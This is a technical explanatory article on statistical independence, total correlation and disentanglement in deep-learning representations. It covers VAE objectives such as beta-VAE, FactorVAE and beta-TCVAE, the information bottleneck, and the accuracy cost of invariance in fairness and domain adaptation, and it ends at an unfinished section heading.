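# Disentangled representations in deep learning: total correlation, invariance and whether statistical independence helps classification

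## What independence, disentanglement and invariance mean

A neural network that classifies images first turns each image x into a list of numbers, z = (z₁, …, z_d). A final layer, often linear, then predicts the label y from that list. The list is the network's representation of the image, and each number in it is a feature. One long-standing proposal is that the features should be statistically independent, so that the values of some give no information about the values of the others. Researchers disagree about whether training should aim for independence and whether it would help classification.

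The proposal grew out of a broader hope in *Representation Learning* (2012), where Bengio, Courville and Vincent argued that data arise from many interacting sources, such as the lights, shapes and materials in a scene, and that a good representation would separate them. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argues that if a linear function of a few features could recover each source, a new supervised task would be much easier to learn, because the learner could focus on the parts relevant to the task. Bengio and colleagues also remarked that different sources tend to change independently in the data. If that is right, features that track the sources will be independent too. Much of the dispute is about the converse, whether independent features will track the sources.

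### Factors of variation

A simple data set might contain pictures of a single shape on a black background. The shape is on the left or right, small or large, and blue or red, so there are eight possible pictures. Position, size and colour are the factors of variation, meaning properties that vary across the data and help determine the input. dSprites, a standard test data set in this field, is similar, but its factors are shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position.

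In a toy example like this, the factors are known because whoever drew the pictures chose them. Photographs come with no such list, and *Deep Learning of Representations* says that what the underlying factors are "is not obvious". Even position can be described by different factors. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) point out that a ball's place on a field can be recorded as two Cartesian coordinates or as a distance and an angle. Either pair determines the picture. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the Cartesian coordinates are independent but the distance and angle in general are not, so assuming independent factors gives a reason to prefer the Cartesian pair. Without that assumption, choosing between the pairs requires some other criterion.

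### Measuring dependence

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is low when one value has most of the probability and highest when all values are equally likely (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011, *Multivariate information measures*). Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; a nat is about 1.44 bits. If the eight pictures are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, with position, size and colour contributing 1 bit each.

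The mutual information of two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(a; b) = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b).

Size and colour share no information in the set of eight equally likely pictures. Suppose instead that 90% of large shapes are red and 90% of small ones are blue. Each property alone is still evenly split, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. But knowing the size now leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour, so the pair has a joint entropy of 1.47 bits and a mutual information of 0.53 bits.

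Total correlation (TC) extends this to any number of features. Watanabe introduced it in 1960, and other fields know it as multi-information or integration. It is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC(z) = Σᵢ H(zᵢ) − H(z).

An equivalent definition uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. TC is the divergence of the features' actual joint distribution from the one they would have if each kept its own distribution but ignored the rest:

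TC(z) = KL( p(z) ‖ Πᵢ p(zᵢ) ) = E[ log p(z) − Σᵢ log p(zᵢ) ].

Taking the expectation term by term gives back the entropies. Because TC is a KL divergence, it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. TC is therefore zero if and only if all the features are independent, as Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018) note in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*. In coding terms, TC is the average number of extra bits used by compressing each feature separately instead of jointly.

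With two features, TC is just their mutual information. With more, Timme and colleagues show that it splits into a chain,

TC(z) = I(z₁; z₂) + I(z₁, z₂; z₃) + …,

in which each new term is the information that one more feature shares with all the features before it, taken together.

### A Gaussian pair and three bits

Let two features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. The entropy of a Gaussian vector of n features depends only on its covariance matrix Σ, through the formula ½ ln((2πe)ⁿ det Σ). Each feature alone therefore has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe), about 1.42 nats. The determinant for the pair is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which makes the joint entropy about 2.01 nats. In the subtraction the 2πe terms cancel, as *There and Back Again* (2026) shows for any correlation ρ, and what remains is

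TC = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) = −½ ln(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.83 nats,

or about 1.2 bits. The scale is far from linear. A correlation of 0.5 gives only 0.14 nats, and as the correlation approaches 1 the TC grows without limit.

Jointly Gaussian features are independent if their correlation is zero, but this does not hold for features in general. For example, let z₁ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let z₂ be its square. Their correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel, yet z₁ completely determines z₂, and the total correlation (TC) is 0.92 bits.

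Three bits can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and c is their XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For any two of the three bits, all four combinations are equally likely, so their mutual information is zero. But any two bits determine the third. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so TC = 1 bit. The KL form gives the same answer. Only four triples occur, each with probability 1/4, whereas independence would give each of them probability 1/8. The ratio is always 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. In the chain of Timme and colleagues, I(a; b) is 0 and I(a, b; c) is 1 bit.

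Features can be unrelated in three increasingly strong senses. They are uncorrelated when no pair has a linear relation, pairwise independent when no pair has a relation of any kind, and mutually independent when no group of any size does. Mutual independence implies pairwise independence, which implies zero correlation for features with finite variance, but neither converse holds. A TC of zero means mutual independence. A training method that only removes correlations would leave the XOR triple unchanged because its features are already uncorrelated.

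TC has two weaknesses that matter for interpreting experiments. The first is that very different arrangements can have the same TC. Timme and colleagues give the case of two identical bits beside a constant, which also has a TC of 1 bit although all of the dependence lies in one pair. The second is that TC is hard to estimate. Laparra, Johnson and colleagues (2020) observe in *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* that measures of this family need an accurate estimate of the joint density, which is infeasible in high dimensions, and that most people use correlations instead because they are easy and reliable. Their method avoids estimating the joint density. It repeatedly transforms each feature into a Gaussian and rotates the result until only independent Gaussians remain, adding up the changes in the features' separate entropies along the way.

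### Three different properties

Independence is a property of the features alone. If each image were given the full set of features of another image picked at random, the joint distribution of the features and their TC would stay the same, but the features would carry no information about the images they were paired with. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, where they describe independence as intrinsic to the representation and argue that disentanglement must also involve the data.

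Features are disentangled when each one tracks a single factor. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, state this as a condition on the map from factors to features. In the simplest case, each feature must be a function of only one factor. They also require that a decoder can rebuild the image from the features, which rules out features that track nothing. The order of the features does not matter, nor does the scale on which each one represents its factor. The condition also does not depend on how often different combinations of factor values occur.

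Some researchers instead define disentanglement as statistical independence. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a representation disentangled when its TC is zero, and Gao and colleagues likewise use the term "in the sense of statistical independence". *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) traces how the formal definition has changed. One framework it describes scores three things separately: how many factors each feature captures, how many features it takes to describe each factor, and how much information about a factor the individual features hold. A claim that a method "improves disentanglement" can therefore mean that the features became less dependent or that they came to match the factors, and only the second meaning requires knowing what the factors are.

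Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as any variable n that affects the input but has no information about the label, so I(y; n) = 0. They call a representation z invariant to n when I(z; n) = 0. What counts as a nuisance depends on the task and the data. Position is a nuisance when the label is the shape's colour, but not when the label is position. In the set where large shapes are mostly red, a person might judge size irrelevant to colour, but it is not a nuisance because it has 0.53 bits of information about the label.

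Bengio and colleagues warned early on against confusing invariance with disentanglement. An invariant representation discards the nuisance factor, while a disentangled one keeps it in a separate feature. A network that outputs zero for every image is invariant to everything, so invariance is useful only in features that still predict the label.

Each row of the table uses the toy pictures to show one of the three properties without the other two. The bits p, s and c stand for position, size and colour, ⊕ means XOR, and the label is the colour.

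| Features | Size and colour in the data | TC | Disentangled | Invariant to position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p⊕s, s⊕c, p⊕s⊕c | independent | 0 | no | no |
| p, s, c | agree nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | yes | no |
| s, c, s⊕c | independent | 1 bit | no | yes |

The features p⊕s, s⊕c and p⊕s⊕c lose no information, because each of the eight pictures has its own triple. They are also independent, yet none of them alone gives any information about position, size or colour. Learning that p⊕s is 1, for example, does not change the probability of left or right. The features p, s and c are fully disentangled, and they are dependent only because the factors are. Simon and colleagues give a less artificial example, hair length and gender, which are distinct concepts but often go together. The features s, c and s⊕c repeat the XOR example and leave out position.

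Everything above concerns marginal independence, meaning independence across the whole data set. Features are class-conditionally independent if they are independent among images with the same label, which is measured by TC(z|y) = Σᵢ H(zᵢ|y) − H(z|y). Neither kind of independence implies the other. Two features that both copy the label are independent within each class but dependent overall. If the label is instead the XOR of two independent fair coin flips, the flips are independent overall, but within each class either flip determines the other.

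### The main positions

Achille and Soatto favour independent features because they expect them to simplify the classifier's rule, and they argue that regularised training already pushes networks towards such features. Other researchers add TC as a penalty when they train autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then rebuild it), hoping to recover the factors. Yang and colleagues accept that independence is necessary for disentanglement but deny that it is enough. Simon and colleagues and Matthes and colleagues define factors by how each one changes the image rather than by independence, and they allow factors to be dependent. Amjad and Geiger (2019), in *Class-Conditional Compression and Disentanglement*, would ask for independence only within each class, and only "if some kind of disentanglement is preferable at all".

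## The case for penalising dependence in autoencoders

The idea that a good code has independent parts is older than deep learning. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses recode their signals to reduce redundancy, which is whatever one part of a signal reveals about another. By the end of the 1980s Barlow and colleagues were looking for codes with independent features that lose nothing about the input. Researchers call these factorial codes, because the probability of a whole code is the product of the probabilities of its features. For discrete inputs, a code that loses nothing has the same joint entropy as the input. This fixes the joint entropy in the formula for TC, so the most independent features are those whose separate entropies have the smallest sum.

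A factorial code makes it easy to tell how unusual an input is. With 20 independent yes-or-no features, 20 probabilities are enough to work out the probability of any combination. Without independence, each of the more than one million possible combinations may need its own probability.

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way to train a network towards a factorial code, in which the features are statistically independent. Each feature has its own predictor, which learns to predict the feature's value from all the others, while the encoder learns to produce features that are hard to predict. Because the predictors can be nonlinear, the method can in principle remove dependence that leaves no correlation, such as that between a variable distributed symmetrically about zero and its square. Schmidhuber expected factorial codes to help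 with segmentation, speed up supervised learning and make novel inputs easier to detect.

Bengio and colleagues brought the idea into deep learning, hoping that separated sources would make later tasks easier to learn. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, list what researchers came to expect of disentangled features: learning from few labels, transfer to new tasks, removal of nuisances, and answers to questions about what would happen if one factor changed. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, point out that a classifier can ignore a nuisance that has its own feature. They want to find the factors without labels because labels are expensive, sometimes inconsistent, and leave out factors that people find hard to identify.

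### The VAE objective

Most of the later work uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). The encoder of a VAE gives each image x a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for every feature. The feature is then a random draw,

zⱼ = μⱼ(x) + σⱼ(x) εⱼ,

where εⱼ is standard Gaussian noise. A decoder rebuilds the image from these draws. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the images:

E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

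Here q(z|x) is the distribution from which the encoder draws features for x, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image. The designer fixes the prior p(z) in advance, usually as a set of independent standard Gaussians. The expectation is high when reconstructions are accurate. The KL term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution for an image moves away from the prior. The expectation minus the KL penalty is a lower bound on the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the data, so it is usually called the evidence lower bound.

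With Gaussian features the cost has a simple formula:

KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ² ).

A feature whose mean is always 0 and whose noise variance is always 1 carries no information and has a KL penalty of zero. If instead the mean varies from image to image with average 0 and variance 0.99, and the noise variance is 0.01, the feature still has variance 1 over the whole data set, but its average KL penalty is −½ ln 0.01, or about 2.30 nats.

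### Splitting the KL term

The distribution of the sampled features over the whole data set is the aggregate posterior, q(z). Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used it to show what the KL term contains. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) and by the product of its marginals q(zⱼ) gives

log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / Πⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)].

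The final sum relies on the prior's being a product of separate distributions. Averaging over images and noise turns each logarithm into a familiar quantity:

E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ] = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

The KL term is therefore the information that the features carry about the image, plus their total correlation, plus the divergence of each feature's overall distribution from the prior. Even an ordinary VAE penalises total correlation, although its loss has no separate term for it.

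The formula adds up the penalty feature by feature, so two features with the variances from the example above (0.99 for the mean and 0.01 for the noise) have a total penalty of 4.61 nats whether or not they are correlated. If their means are jointly Gaussian and independent, all 4.61 nats are information about the image. If the means instead have a correlation of 0.9, 0.79 nats are TC and only 3.82 nats are information. The correlated pair gives the decoder less information for the same penalty, so training already favours independent features to some extent.

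### From beta-VAE to a penalty on TC alone

In 2017 Higgins and colleagues introduced beta-VAE, which multiplies the whole KL term by a constant β greater than 1 and so raises the weight on all three of its parts. Kim and Mnih attribute both the method's success and its main drawback to this heavier weighting. Penalising the divergence of q(z) from the prior more heavily encourages independence, but penalising I(x; z) more heavily makes the encoder discard information, which worsens reconstructions. If β is too large, the features no longer hold enough information to recover the factors. In 2018 Burgess and colleagues proposed a variant, AnnealedVAE, which replaces the usual penalty with γ|KL − C| and raises the target C during training so that the features can carry progressively more information.

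Kim and Mnih argued that an extra penalty on I(x; z) might be neither necessary nor desirable. Their method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ·TC(z). TC is difficult to compute. The aggregate posterior is a mixture with one component for every training image, so evaluating it at a single point takes a pass through the whole data set.

Kim and Mnih avoid this with a classifier. They encode a batch of images and draw a feature vector for each one. They then encode another batch and shuffle it feature by feature, so that z₁ from one image sits beside z₂ from another. Shuffling keeps each feature's own distribution but breaks the links between features. With a large enough batch, the shuffled vectors behave almost like draws from Πⱼ q(zⱼ). A network called the discriminator learns to output the probability D(z) that a vector is real and not shuffled. If it sees equal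 numbers of each and classifies them as well as possible, D/(1 − D) equals the ratio of the two distributions, and therefore

TC(z) ≈ E[ log ( D(z) / (1 − D(z)) ) ],

where the average runs over real vectors. The VAE and the discriminator train together, with each update of the VAE using the latest discriminator.

The XOR triple makes a good test. Each of its four combinations is twice as common among real vectors as among shuffled ones, so the best possible D for a real vector is 2/3. That corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, and log₂ 2 gives the correct TC of 1 bit.

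Real discriminators are less accurate. Kim and Mnih found that theirs consistently underestimated TC. The true TC still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so they concluded the estimate was good enough to train with.

Chen and colleagues optimise an equivalent objective without the extra network. Their method, beta-TCVAE, estimates the aggregate posterior from the current batch. If the batch has M of the N training images, and z⁽ⁱ⁾ is the vector drawn for image i, the estimate is

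log q(z⁽ⁱ⁾) ≈ log [ (1/NM) Σₖ q(z⁽ⁱ⁾|xₖ) ].

A plain average over randomly chosen images would usually be far too low, because a vector drawn for one image has almost no probability under the encodings of the others. The sum therefore always includes the image the vector came from, with weights meant to correct for that inclusion. The same formula, applied to one feature at a time, estimates each q(zⱼ).

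The table gives the weight of each part of the KL term in each objective. FactorVAE has 1 + γ in the TC column because the ordinary VAE objective already contains TC once.

| Objective | I(x; z) | TC(z) | Divergence of each feature from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| beta-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| beta-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

DIP-VAE, another method from the same period, pushes the covariance matrix of the features towards the identity instead of estimating total correlation. Version I uses the means of the features, and version II uses the sampled features.

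The batch estimate is biased, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. On average, it falls below the true value of E[log q(z)]. Since TC is a difference between such terms, these errors can make the estimated TC too high or too low. In *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) tested the estimators on Gaussian features whose TC they could calculate. The weighted estimate above tended to be too low. A second version, which samples the batch without replacement, was fairly accurate with fewer than four features, but with more features it was too high whenever the true TC was small. Their analysis suggests that the error can grow with the number of features in use. Training could then lower the estimated TC by switching features off, without making the remaining ones more independent.

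### The results of 2018

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with beta-VAE on dSprites, which they call 2D Shapes, and on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 images of an object in a coloured room. Their disentanglement score measures how accurately a simple rule guesses which factor they held fixed, given only which feature varied least.

On 2D Shapes, the best setting of FactorVAE (γ = 40) had a mean score of about 0.82 over ten random seeds, against about 0.73 for beta-VAE (β = 4). Both had a reconstruction error of around 45, so FactorVAE's higher score did not come with worse reconstructions. On 3D Shapes the best mean scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error, 3515 against 3570. Neither method reliably captured which shape was in the picture on 2D Shapes, and in many runs on 3D Shapes neither separated shape from size well.

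Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for beta-TCVAE on dSprites and on synthetic 3D faces. They used a score that is higher when one feature has much more information about a factor than any other feature. Beta-TCVAE models with lower TC had clearly higher scores when averaged over 40 random starts, and the relation was weaker for beta-VAE. On pictures of chairs, beta-VAE learned features for viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest. Beta-TCVAE learned these and also two subtler properties, the material and the rotation of swivel legs.

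Removing the penalty on I(x; z) altogether made no significant difference to the results, which supports the view that the weight on TC is the one worth tuning. But beta-TCVAE was unreliable. Although the better half of its runs scored fairly well, the rest could still score poorly.

The conditions in these experiments favoured the penalty, because dSprites and 3D Shapes contain every combination of factor values, which makes the true factors independent. Kim and Mnih say that their definition of disentanglement suits such synthetic data better than most realistic data. They also stress that low TC is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, because uninformative features can have it too, so they compare methods at similar reconstruction errors. Locatello and colleagues later proved that independence alone cannot identify the factors. In a much larger comparison, they also found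 that the random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of objective.

Penalising dependence between every pair of features may also be too strict. For four features, TC splits exactly into a part within pairs and a part between them:

TC(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄) = I(z₁; z₂) + I(z₃; z₄) + I(z₁, z₂; z₃, z₄).

Chen, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE*, penalise only the dependence between groups of features. Features within a group can depend on each other, so several of them can together represent a complicated property. They trained more than 100,000 models on five data sets and concluded that in most settings groups of one feature, which give the ordinary β-TCVAE, were not the best choice.

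### Explaining the dependence in the input

The methods so far treat TC as a cost to add to a generative model. Gao and colleagues start from the input instead. The pixels of an image depend heavily on one another, and their objective asks how much of that dependence the features account for. The dependence that z explains is

TC(x; z) = TC(x) − TC(x|z),

where TC(x|z) is the dependence left among the pixels once the features are known. Training maximises TC(x; z) − TC(z), the dependence explained minus the dependence among the features themselves. The highest possible value is TC(x). A code reaches it when the features are independent and the pixels are independent given the features.

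Suppose an image consists of three pixels that all copy one fair coin toss, so that TC(x) is 2 bits. A single feature that records the toss explains all 2 bits and has no other feature to depend on, so the objective is 2. Three features that each copy a different pixel also explain all 2 bits, but their own TC is 2 bits, so the objective falls to 0. If a fourth pixel is pure noise, a feature that records it adds nothing to the objective, because the pixel shares no information with the rest of the image. This is the main difference from I(x; z), which counts information about isolated noise in the same way as information about structure that many pixels share.

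The two approaches are closer than they look. When the encoder draws each feature separately, the objective of Gao and colleagues equals

Σᵢ I(xᵢ; z) − Σⱼ I(zⱼ; x).

Gao and colleagues derive a lower bound on this objective that they can optimise. If the decoder also treats the pixels as independent given z, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the bound matches the ordinary VAE objective apart from a constant. One can therefore read a plain VAE with β = 1 as explaining the dependence between pixels with features that depend little on each other. The bound no longer matches the VAE objective when the decoder is flexible enough to model the dependence between pixels without using the features. A VAE may then ignore z entirely, whereas Gao and colleagues' objective would be zero or less for such a solution.

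### Sampled features and mean features

All these penalties on TC apply to the features the encoder samples. People who use a trained VAE for another task usually discard the noise and take the means μⱼ as the representation. The sampled features can be almost independent while the means are strongly dependent.

Take two features whose means have variance 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the noise variance be 0.99. Each sampled feature then has variance 1. The noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, so the only covariance comes from the means and equals 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The correlation of the sampled features is therefore just 0.009. If everything is Gaussian, the means have the 0.83 nats of TC that go with a correlation of 0.9, while the TC of the sampled features is only

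−½ ln(1 − 0.009²) ≈ 0.00004 nats.

Even with a weight of 40, the penalty on the sampled features would be less than 0.002 nats, so changing them to reduce it would barely lower the training loss. The means vary very little, but that does not lower their TC, because TC does not depend on scale.

Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the means are jointly Gaussian and the noise variances stay between two positive limits, the TC of the sampled features has an upper bound that depends only on those limits and the number of features. The TC of the means can still be arbitrarily large. In the example above, as the correlation of the means approaches 1, their TC goes to infinity, but the TC of the sampled features never exceeds about 0.00005 nats.

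Locatello and colleagues measured the gap in thousands of trained models. For each model they encoded 10,000 images, once with noise and once without, and fitted a Gaussian to each set of features. The TC of a fitted Gaussian depends only on its covariance matrix:

TC = ½ ( Σⱼ ln Var(zⱼ) − ln det Cov(z) ).

For beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, a stronger penalty lowered the TC of the sampled features on every data set but substantially raised the TC of the means. The rise was milder for FactorVAE. DIP-VAE-I kept the TC of the means low, as expected, since it penalises their covariance directly. When TC is estimated with a Gaussian fit, a high value is strong evidence of dependence, but a low value does not rule out nonlinear dependence.

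Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, found a less damaging explanation for why stronger penalties appeared to make the features people use in practice more dependent. They examined 9,000 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released and sorted the features by their noise. Active features have little noise and carry the information the decoder uses. Passive features have a noise variance close to 1 and a mean close to 0, and the decoder does not use them. Mixed features are active for some images and passive for others.

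The pair in the worked example would count as passive. It also just misses the threshold in *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019), where a feature is active only if the variance of its mean exceeds 0.01.

When Bonheme and Grzes removed the passive features, the means and the sampled features had similar TC. Passive features accounted for most of the gap between the two, and mixed features added a little. This also explains why the gap widens with β, since a stronger penalty on the KL term makes more features passive. Training pushes the mean of a passive feature towards zero, but nothing in the objective prevents the small remaining variation from correlating with an active feature. In one beta-VAE they tracked through training, the correlations of the passive features were often high and changed a lot between checkpoints.

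The finding restores part of the original case, because in these models the features that carried most of the information were about as independent without noise as with it. The passive means still matter to the many people who rescale every feature to the same variance before training a classifier, since rescaling would make a tiny leftover signal as large as a real one. Bonheme and Grzes suggest dropping the passive features, especially before using a method sensitive to correlated inputs. The encoder's variances show which ones to drop, so this needs no labels or retraining.

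Cheng and colleagues instead change the training by adding a penalty on the encoder's noise variance, summed over the features. They adjust the penalty's weight to keep the sum roughly between 0.01 and 0.04. The sampled features then stay close to their means, so penalising the total correlation (TC) of the samples also controls the TC of the means. On dSprites, this removed nearly all of the gap between the two TC values.

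The repair has a side effect called factor disintegration, in which several independent features each capture part of one factor. In one model of 3D Shapes, two almost uncorrelated features each tracked part of the object's colour, with R² scores of 0.23 and 0.17, while a single feature tracked orientation with a score of 0.97. The variance penalty may contribute to this, because a feature the decoder does not need can no longer fill up with noise.

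Penalising the means directly, as DIP-VAE-I does, avoids the gap only for correlations. Cheng and colleagues found a DIP-VAE-I model in which two features both encoded wall colour and were clearly dependent, even though they were almost uncorrelated.

The simplest option is to give the classifier either the sampled features, noise included, or both the mean and the standard deviation. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) compares such choices by training a two-layer classifier on features from four VAEs with different decoders. The choice changed the results by at most 1.5%, so it hardly mattered for that classifier.

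## The case that compression makes classifiers' features invariant and independent

Unlike an autoencoder, which has to keep enough information to rebuild its input, a classifier can discard nearly everything that doesn't help it predict the label. Achille and Soatto argue that discarding this information produces good features. In their account, ordinary training already compresses, and compression should make features invariant and lower their total correlation (TC), so neither property needs a separate penalty.

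### Four properties and one loss

Achille and Soatto want a representation z to be sufficient, which means it keeps all the information the input has about the label, so I(z; y) = I(x; y). Among sufficient representations, they want a minimal one, for which I(z; x) is as small as possible. They also want z to be invariant to nuisances, so that the classifier cannot rely on accidental links between nuisances and labels in the training set. Any one-to-one recoding of z has these three properties too, so they add a fourth requirement, which is to choose the recoding with the lowest total correlation. They expect low total correlation to simplify the classifier's rule, which is separate from the claim that compression reduces total correlation.

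In 1999 Tishby, Pereira and Bialek combined the first two properties in a single loss, the information bottleneck:

L = H(y|z) + β I(z; x).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known. In practice it becomes the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. The second term adds a penalty of β for each unit of information that the features contain about the input.

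When colour is the label for the eight equally likely toy pictures, keeping the colour bit adds a penalty of β and removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, so it is worthwhile whenever β is below 1. Keeping the position bit adds the same penalty without removing any uncertainty, so it is never worthwhile. The best representation for a small positive β is therefore colour alone, which is both sufficient and minimal. In general, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient representation as β approaches zero. The loss has no term for nuisances or for TC.

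### Why compression removes nuisances

Let n be a nuisance, which by definition is independent of the label, and let the features depend on n only through the image. If z is sufficient, then

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

The right-hand side is the surplus, the information about the image beyond what the label requires. The proof has four steps.

1. The network computes z from the image alone, so z cannot have more information about the label and the nuisance together than it has about the image: I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n).
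2. The information about the pair splits in two: I(z; y, n) = I(z; n) + I(z; y|n).
3. Because y and n are independent, knowing n alone leaves H(y) unchanged. Knowing n as well as z can only reduce the uncertainty about y. Together these give I(z; y|n) ≥ I(z; y).
4. Sufficiency means that I(z; y) = I(x; y). Substituting this and rearranging gives the bound.

In the toy pictures, the features p, s and c hold 3 bits of information about the image, but 1 bit is enough to determine the label. The surplus of 2 bits is exactly the amount of nuisance information in position and size together. If c is the only feature, the surplus is zero, so no nuisance information can remain.

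Achille and Soatto also prove a converse. For any data set with discrete labels, one can write the image as a function of the label and some nuisance independent of the label. The bound is an equality for that nuisance, apart from a residual of at most H(y|x), which is zero when the image fully determines the label. In that case, a sufficient representation is as insensitive as possible to nuisances if and only if it is minimal.

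The result explains why noise and narrow layers should favour invariance. If a second layer z₂ receives the image only through a first layer z₁, and z₂ is still sufficient, then

I(z₂; n) ≤ I(z₁; z₂) − I(x; y).

Anything that restricts the flow of information between layers lowers this limit. A pooling layer does so by having fewer outputs than inputs, and dropout does so by switching features off at random. Depth also helps. Each layer receives information about the image only through the layer before it, so information about a nuisance cannot increase from one layer to the next.

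All of this assumes that the last layer is still sufficient. A bottleneck limits how much information gets through but does not determine which information, so the classification loss has to preserve what is relevant to the label. Achille and Soatto note that sufficiency becomes harder to achieve as networks grow. They also note that skip connections in residual networks let information bypass individual layers, so the depth argument applies only from block to block in those networks.

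### Attributes that go with the label

The third step of the proof fails if n is related to the label, as is the case for many attributes that people want a model to ignore. In the toy set where 90% of large shapes are red and 90% of small ones are blue, any features that determine the colour must also contain at least 0.53 bits of information about size, so no representation of these pictures can be both sufficient and invariant to size.

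Enforcing the invariance anyway makes errors unavoidable. If the features have the same distribution for large and small shapes, the classifier must predict "red" equally often for both. Its error rate on each group is at least the gap between that shared rate and the group's true share of red shapes. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although a classifier that simply looked at the colour would make no errors. The general form of this bound is

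e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates in the two groups and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of positive labels. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, use it to argue against removing all demographic information from a model's features, and they point out that the whole cost may fall on one group.

A similar problem arises when a network learns from labelled images from one source and must classify unlabelled images from another. A common method trains the features until a discriminator cannot tell which source an image came from. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved for two-class problems that

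ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

whenever d_Y ≥ d_Z. Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on the first (source) and second (target) sets of images, d_Y is the distance between their label distributions, and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. Both distances are square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. If the labels have different distributions, making the features more alike raises the minimum total error.

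Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digit images with different label distributions. Accuracy on the target images rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source images kept improving. This fits the theorem but does not prove that label differences caused the decline, because alignment can fail without them. In an example from the same paper, source points lie between −1 and 0, target points lie between 1 and 2, and the positives are the points between −0.5 and 1.5. Shifting both intervals onto the range from 0 to 1 aligns them perfectly but puts the positives from each on top of the negatives from the other. Any classifier's error rates on the source and target then add up to 1, although a simple rule makes no errors on the original points. The label distributions are identical here, so the theorem's lower bound is zero.

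*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a similar lower bound for groups of people, but it also proves that invariant features lead to similar accuracy for each group if the groups' best decision rules are close.

A weaker requirement avoids most of the cost. It asks for invariance only among images with the same label, so that I(z; n|y) = 0. Compression leads to this kind of invariance even when the attribute is related to the label. With y held fixed, the features still cannot have more information about n than about the image, so for a sufficient z

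I(z; n|y) ≤ I(z; x|y) = I(z; x) − I(x; y).

In the toy data set where colour and size are correlated, the minimal representation keeps the 0.53 bits of information about size that colour provides and drops the rest. The information bottleneck therefore does not require the harmful kind of invariance, which comes from methods that remove an attribute from the features across the whole data set.

Parikh and colleagues compared two requirements, invariance across the whole data set and invariance within each class, on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the main comparison, they widened the difference between the groups by deleting half the positive examples from one of them. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the tabular data, invariance across the whole data set lowered the score by 0.07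 to 0.19, while invariance within each class lowered it by at most 0.03. On the Dutch data set, the unconstrained model scored 0.90, the fully invariant one 0.71 and the one invariant within classes 0.89.

On the X-rays, either kind of invariance reduced performance by only about 0.01, but the methods also removed less information about the patient's group. Separate classifiers could still predict the group from the features with an AUROC above 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Even on the tabular data, no method removed the information completely. Parikh and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of benefits from invariance may reflect incomplete removal.

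*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the trade-off between fairness and accuracy as a conflict between invariance requirements. It recommends causal methods that block only the unfair or spurious routes from an attribute to the prediction.

### Whether networks compress

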